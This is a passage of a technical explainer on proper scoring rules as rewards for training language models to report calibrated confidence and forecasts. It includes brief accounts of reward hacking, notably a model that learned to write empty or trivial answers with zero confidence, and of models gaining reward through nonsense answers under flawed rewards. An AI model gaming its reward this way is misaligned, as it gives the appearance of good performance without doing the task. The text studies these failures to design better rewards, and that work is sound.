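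Proper rewards also differ in which mistakes they penalise more. The Brier score penalises overstating a probability by 0.2 as much as understating it by 0.2, but other proper rewards penalise one of these errors less. Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards from those that penalise overconfidence least to those that penalise underconfidence least. The trained models' average confidence mostly followed that order, with the correctness reward producing the most overconfident models. All but the correctness reward have the same optimum, so the differences among their models reflect how far training still was from reaching it.

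### The same reward as an exam

Giving up is sometimes right. For example, "unknown" may be the best reply to a medical question that a model would get right 60% of the time. The objection to the log reward is that its 65% threshold is a side effect of the weights, and the developer would do better to choose a threshold deliberately.

Exams have long set such thresholds by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues give India's national entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples, and propose grading language models the same way, with the rule written into each question: "Answer only if you are > t confident". A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1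 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues cite SimpleQA results in which OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, it scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

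Neither model in that comparison had been told about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that the penalty should be stated, to test whether the model can adjust to it, because otherwise the grade depends on whether the developer guessed the examiner's threshold. When they stated the rule to four leading models from 2025, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Withholding a reply when two attempts disagreed raised scores under this rule, though it had lowered them under plain accuracy grading.

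A stated confidence answers many such exams at once. A model that says "70%" has in effect chosen to answer in every exam with a threshold below 70% and to leave the question blank in every stricter one. If w(t) is the weight given to the exam with threshold t, the total reward is

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer, and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

With the weights w(t) = 2(1 − t), which integrate to 1, the first integral is 2c − c², or 1 − (1 − c)². In the second, 1 − t cancels and leaves −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c². These are the two RLCR rewards, so a model's RLCR reward is the weighted average of its marks over exams of every strictness.

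Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward has this form, apart from constants that favour right answers. Choosing a reward therefore means deciding how much each threshold matters. RLCR puts three quarters of its weight on thresholds below 50% and 1% on those above 90%. Equal weights give a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which punishes confident mistakes much more than RLCR does. The log score would need a weight proportional to 1/t on each threshold t. These weights add up to infinity near t = 0, so the log score can't be an average of exams unless the developer sets a floor.

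A developer who wants a threshold for answering as well as graded confidence can add a reward for "I don't know". Under RLCR, a model that has a chance p of being right and states that confidence honestly earns p² on average. A reward of t² for abstaining therefore makes the model answer only when p is above t. For a threshold of 30%, that reward is 0.09.

Tan and colleagues suggest another method, which subtracts from f and g their values at the chosen threshold, but it doesn't put the threshold where they intend. With RLCR and a threshold of 30%, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes (p − 0.3)². If a model has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.04 for an honest attempt and 0.09 for a nonsense answer with zero confidence. The honest attempt has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

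Training with a single threshold teaches a model much less about its own uncertainty. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then made the model answer every HotpotQA question and state a confidence, its ECE was 0.31, barely better than with the correctness reward. Under the abstention reward, the model only had to learn whether its chance of success was above or below one half. But a percentage is often odd in a reply. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a reply in which a model is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

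### Training only the confidence

The trap disappears if the confidence reward can't affect the answer. Rewarding Doubt, by Paul Stangel, David Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trains stated confidence with a clipped log score and no reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues adapted this to reasoning models, using the Brier score and starting from their model already trained for correctness. When the reward applied to the whole response, the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08 when the reward applied only to the analysis and the confidence.

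With the answer protected in this way, the log score is as safe as the Brier score. The adapted method was still worse than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones: its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor place to start, or that learning both tasks together helps. DCPO trains both together but keeps their rewards separate, and it had higher accuracy than RLCR in its developers' tests, so joint training doesn't require a combined reward.

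### Confidences that cluster on a few values

A reward can only reinforce numbers that the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three post-trained models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, before any confidence training. Each almost always wrote one of a few high values, whether its answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of its stated confidences were below 50%.

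After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still mostly used the same few confidence values. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell but its AUROC didn't rise, because training mostly shifted probability among those values until they matched the model's average accuracy. From an easier to a harder maths benchmark, its accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

This happens because, as with a correctness reward, the push on a number's logit is proportional to how often the model already writes that number. Suppose a model is right half the time on some kind of question, but almost always writes "95%" and writes "50%" only once in 1,000 attempts. Writing "50%", which matches the model's accuracy, gets 0.20 more reward on average, but the push on its logit is only about 0.0002. If training samples 32 attempts at a question, there is a 97% chance that none contains "50%".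 Pretraining avoids this problem because the log score gives a strong correction when a token the model considered improbable appears in the text.

Clustering may explain why RLCR's results vary between models. Starting from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, Damani and colleagues got confidences across the whole range on HotpotQA. Starting from Qwen3-8B, they reduced ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23. With the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. A model could get roughly the same result by lowering the confidence it usually states to its average accuracy.

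CalibSFT, the preliminary fine-tuning stage in the *Pitfalls* paper, is meant to spread out the model's stated confidences. For each question, the researchers sample 50 responses and give each one a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Since 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns reasoning only from the correct responses but learns confidence from all of them.

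They prove that these blended targets keep the honest probability optimal under any strictly proper score, because a question's targets average to the model's chance of being right. But the fine-tuning applies the log loss to the digits of the confidence so, as with ordinary confidence labels, a model that is right 70% of the time and can't tell which answers are right will learn to write "85%" in 70% of its responses and "35%" in the rest. Selecting equal numbers of examples for each target distorts these proportions further. These flaws matter less in a preliminary stage, because the model only has to write a wide enough range of numbers for later training with the reward to select among them. Across 16 benchmarks, starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination for all five confidence-training methods tested, including RLCR, DCPO and Rewarding Doubt, while accuracy stayed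 similar.

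## Rewarding probability forecasts of events

A model that forecasts an election or an inflation figure can't influence the result, so it gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. Its only answer is a probability, so any strictly proper score can serve as the reward, with no added reward for being right. The developer still has to choose a score, and some common training settings undo the incentive that score creates.

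Developers train the model on questions about past events whose outcomes they already know, and show it only news from before a cutoff date. The model reasons, writes a probability and receives the score.

### Five proper rewards compared

Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, once with each of five strictly proper rewards. Each run used the same data and optimiser, took 200 training steps and sampled eight forecasts per question. The researchers tested each trained model on 965 other questions, and the answer was yes for 28.5% of them.

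The rewards differ in which probabilities they most encourage a forecaster to get right. Just as the RLCR reward averages exams with different thresholds, each proper score corresponds to a supply of tickets at different prices. Each ticket pays 1 if the event happens, and a forecaster who reports p buys every ticket priced below p. The Brier score has the same number of tickets at every price. The log score has a supply proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)) at price x, so it has far more tickets near 0 and 1 than near 0.5. The spherical score has almost three times as many at 0.5 as at either end. The other two rewards, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), are beta scores. Beta(2,8) has 56% of its tickets priced below 0.2, while Beta(8,8) has only 0.4% there because its tickets are concentrated near 0.5.

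In the table, squared error is the two-outcome Brier loss, so lower is better.

| Reward | Log score | Squared error | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
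| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the model's forecasts. Answering 28.5% to every test question would have given a log score of −0.598 and a squared error of 0.204, and the untrained model did only moderately better. The log and Brier rewards each gave the best result on their own score, but the other three rewards don't fit this pattern. The log-trained and Brier-trained models both beat the spherical-trained model on the spherical score and the beta-trained model on the beta score.

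Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because it barely rewards distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance, and most of these events were unlikely. The other four differed little. Training lowered squared error by about 0.02, while the log and Brier models differed by 0.0005.

Each row also comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the log reward had the lower average squared error (0.1651 against 0.1662) and the AUROCs were equal. The log reward again had the lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), although its worst run (0.063) was less well calibrated than the best Brier run (0.059). The training settings were the same for every reward, but the runs didn't use equal computation because some models wrote about seven times as much as others.

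They also estimated where each improvement came from, using a statistical model that divides forecasting error into bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. The table shows each part's contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's squared error. A negative number means the part got worse.

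| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The log and Brier rewards each reduced the estimated error by about 10%, but the log-trained model's forecasts were less noisy, while the Brier-trained model's were more informative. The repeated runs showed the same contrast. Noise partly cancels when several forecasts are combined, and taking the median of five lowered squared error by 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0026 for the log-trained one. Someone who acts on a single forecast has more reason to prefer the less noisy model. The two models with the largest gains in information also wrote the longest responses, so the extra information may come from longer reasoning.

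### Paying for better evidence

A proper score also rewards a forecaster for becoming better informed by looking things up. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a model's expected shortfall into two parts. Let q be the forecast that all the available news supports, h the forecast that the articles the model found support, and p the forecast the model reports. The expected shortfall is the average of D(q, h) + D(h, p), where D is KL divergence for the log score and squared distance for the Brier score. The first term shrinks when the model finds better evidence, and the second shrinks when it turns that evidence into better probabilities.

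Researchers trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and forecast 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket, at several dates before each event was settled. The reward was the Brier score. The test events had about eight possible outcomes on average. The Brier loss, which here is the sum of squared errors over all the outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome equal probability would result in a loss of 0.771.

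To separate the effect of finding better articles from that of assigning better probabilities, the researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. Using articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one lowered the loss by 0.011 to 0.016, even when models from other companies read them. Most of the gain therefore came from better probabilities. Some of that improvement came from better default guesses, since the trained model's loss was 0.035 lower even when neither model saw any articles.

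### Training settings that undo a proper reward

An infinite penalty would disrupt training, so developers usually put a floor under the log score. When training with a log reward, Ye and colleagues replaced ln qᵢ with ln max(qᵢ, 0.001). They prove that this version is improper, for the same reason that a minimum probability makes the score improper in a multiple-choice exam. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.0001, for example, a model does best to report zero, which leaves slightly more probability for the other outcomes and raises its average score by about 0.0001.

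The floor also distorts reports of probabilities somewhat above it. Compared with reporting zero, honestly reporting an outcome's true probability δ gains δ ln(δ/0.001) on average from the cases where the outcome happens and loses about δ on average from the cases where it doesn't. Zero is therefore the best report until ln(δ/0.001) reaches 1, at a probability of about 0.27%. Honest reporting loses little on one such outcome, but the loss grows with the number of them. With 20 outcomes at 0.1% each, a model gains about 0.02 per question by reporting zero for all of them.

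Turtel and colleagues avoided this by clipping the forecast instead of the score. Before scoring, they moved any probability below 0.001 or above 0.999 to the nearer of those two limits, so a report of zero no longer earns a perfect score when the event doesn't happen. With more than two outcomes, a developer can raise any probability below a chosen floor to that floor, rescale the probabilities to add up to one, and score the result. Honest reporting is then optimal whenever every true probability is at or above the floor, whereas the Brier score needs no floor.

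A KL penalty for leaving the starting model can also cause a problem by keeping the model close to its original reports even when others would score better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the starting model writes "90%" four times in five and "70%" otherwise. The honest report, "70%", earns 0.04 more on average under the two-outcome Brier score and 0.154 more under the log score. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the optimal model writes "70%" only 27% of the time under the Brier reward and 54% under the log reward. The same penalty is much stronger relative to the Brier reward because the two reports differ less in Brier score. Turtel and colleagues used no penalty.

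They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which pushes yes-or-no forecasts towards certainty. Ye and colleagues worked out what the division does with any number of outcomes. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the scores that the sampled forecasts would receive if outcome k happened. In a large group, training moves the model as if the probability of each outcome were proportional to

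qₖ/σₖ

instead of qₖ. The incentive stays honest only if all the σₖ are equal.

Suppose the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the sampled forecasts are (0.5, 0.35, 0.15), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) in equal proportions. Under the log score, σ is 0.14 for the first two outcomes and 0.45 for the third, because the forecasts for the third differ by the largest ratio. The target becomes about (0.645, 0.322, 0.033), which gives the third outcome a third of its true probability. Under the Brier score, the target becomes about (0.69, 0.23, 0.08). Both targets are overconfident, but other patterns of forecasts can flatten the target or shift probability between outcomes.

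To test this, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division.

| Reward | Division by standard deviation | Brier loss | Log score | Unusable answers out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

With the division, both models had a higher Brier loss than the untrained model's 0.731, and the log-reward model did worse than if it had given every outcome equal probability. Unusable answers, which got the worst possible score, explain about half of the gap in Brier loss between the two Brier-reward runs, but none of the gap between the log-reward runs. The accuracy of the models' top choices didn't differ significantly, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably have missed the increase in loss.

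### Scoring one sampled option

In all these experiments, the developer knows which outcome occurred and can score the whole forecast. In other settings, the developer learns only whether the option the model chose was right. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give the example of sending a court document to a department. If the department is wrong, nobody learns which one would have been right.

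A simple reward still works in this case. The model gives each option a probability pₐ, draws one option according to those probabilities, and receives its correctness minus its stated probability. Let cₐ be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so the reward is cₐ − pₐ. The basic reinforcement-learning update, called REINFORCE, multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln pₐ. Averaged over the model's draws, the update is

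Σₐ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The first step holds because pₐ∇ln pₐ equals ∇pₐ, and the second is the chain rule. The last sum is the Brier loss, so on average the model moves down half the gradient of that loss. Without the subtraction, the update would be Σₐ cₐ∇pₐ, which follows the gradient of the linear score and pushes the model toward certainty.

The developer must treat the subtracted probability as a constant when computing the update. An honest model's average reward is zero. For example, an option with a 90% chance earns 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. A model could get a positive average by flattening its forecast, for instance from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to about (0.47, 0.32, 0.22), but REINFORCE doesn't push it there, because no gradient passes through the reward. The average reward is therefore a poor measure of progress, and a developer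 who has labelled questions should track the Brier score on them.

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, compared this reward with supervised training in a 1.4-billion-parameter model that gives probabilities for listed options instead of writing text. The sampled version began with 200 steps of supervised training and then drew 32 options per question. They subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The figures are averages over three runs.

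| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Unanswerable questions given a confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss plus Brier loss | 72.0% | 0.093 | 17.5% |
| Log loss only | 71.6% | 0.104 | 20.0% |
| Sampled reward | 71.7% | 0.076 | 21.6% |

The sampled reward barely reduced accuracy and gave the lowest ECE, but the model was worse at recognising when a question lacked the evidence needed to answer it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the supervised loss also contained a log term. ECE was lowest in the runs that relied most on the Brier score, whereas Turtel and colleagues found the reverse, so neither rule has a general advantage in calibration. Antunes and colleagues recommend scoring the whole distribution whenever the right option is known, because this reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling.

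### Forecasts over several answers

Locality matters again once a forecast covers three or more outcomes, because the Brier reward then also depends on how the model divided probability among the outcomes that didn't happen.

Suppose the true probabilities are again (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). One sampled forecast is honest and another is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A developer would get the second forecast by asking only for the model's confidence in its top answer and splitting the remainder evenly between the other two. The table shows how much more reward the honest forecast gets.

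| Outcome | Chance | Log reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | −0.02 |
| B | 30% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| C | 10% | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| Average | | 0.052 | 0.020 |

The worse forecast earns the higher reward 70% of the time under the Brier reward, but only 10% of the time under the log reward. Defenders of locality object to this unfairness, but it hardly matters for training in this example, because the worse forecast's lead under the Brier reward is usually very small. The honest forecast's average lead reaches twice its standard error after about 138 questions under the log reward and 144 under the Brier reward.

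The runs without division directly compare the Brier and log rewards on real forecasts with several outcomes. The Brier-trained model was slightly ahead on both the Brier loss and the log score, so locality brought no visible advantage. The log-trained model had a few more unusable answers, which explain part of its deficit, and its reward had the improper floor.

Asking for confidence in only one answer may do more harm. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with an earlier method, OpenForecaster, in which the model states one answer and its confidence. They divided the remaining probability evenly among the other outcomes. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 42.8%, but the Brier loss worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. The even split is a likely reason for the worse loss, though the model also searched for less evidence than before.

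For answers on an ordered scale, such as levels of urgency, a developer may want a score that isn't local. Antunes and colleagues add the ranked probability score to the log loss, so that probability on a level near the correct one is penalized less than probability on a distant one. They leave open whether the addition improves results.

Open questions have no list of options, so the model has to write the candidate answers as well as their probabilities. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to this case. The model reasons once, writes K different answers and gives each a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the K confidences. When a question has only one right answer, the confidences must add up to at most 1.

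In one medical example, the model gives tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. If only tuberculosis is right, the reward is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3, or 0.82. If all three are wrong, it is −0.11. In that case, a log reward would score the probability left for unlisted answers, which is zero here, so the penalty would be infinite.

As in ordinary RLCR, the reward for right answers keeps the model from gaining by listing nonsense answers with 0% confidence. If the model lists three answers, one that has a chance p of being right and is given confidence p adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward, which always rises with p.

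Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with some of the source text removed, and programming problems. They compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLCR and sampled three times. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary RLCR first, then the figure for the version that lists three answers.

| Task | Right answers out of three | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens for all three |
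|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA, text removed | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 1,782 → 622 |
| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 518 → 251 |

The model that listed several answers found more correct ones in far less text than the single-answer model, because the single-answer model often repeated itself. In diagnosis, though, the first answer on the list was correct less often than a single answer from ordinary RLCR, so the method is more useful to a doctor deciding what to test for than to one who wants only the most likely disease.

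Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the set as a whole. When only one answer can be right, this measure compares the sum of the confidences with how often the set contains the right answer, so it can't show whether the model divided that total correctly among the answers. For example, a model that gives each of three answers a confidence of 0.3 looks calibrated if the set contains the right answer 90% of the time, even if the first answer is right 80% of the time.
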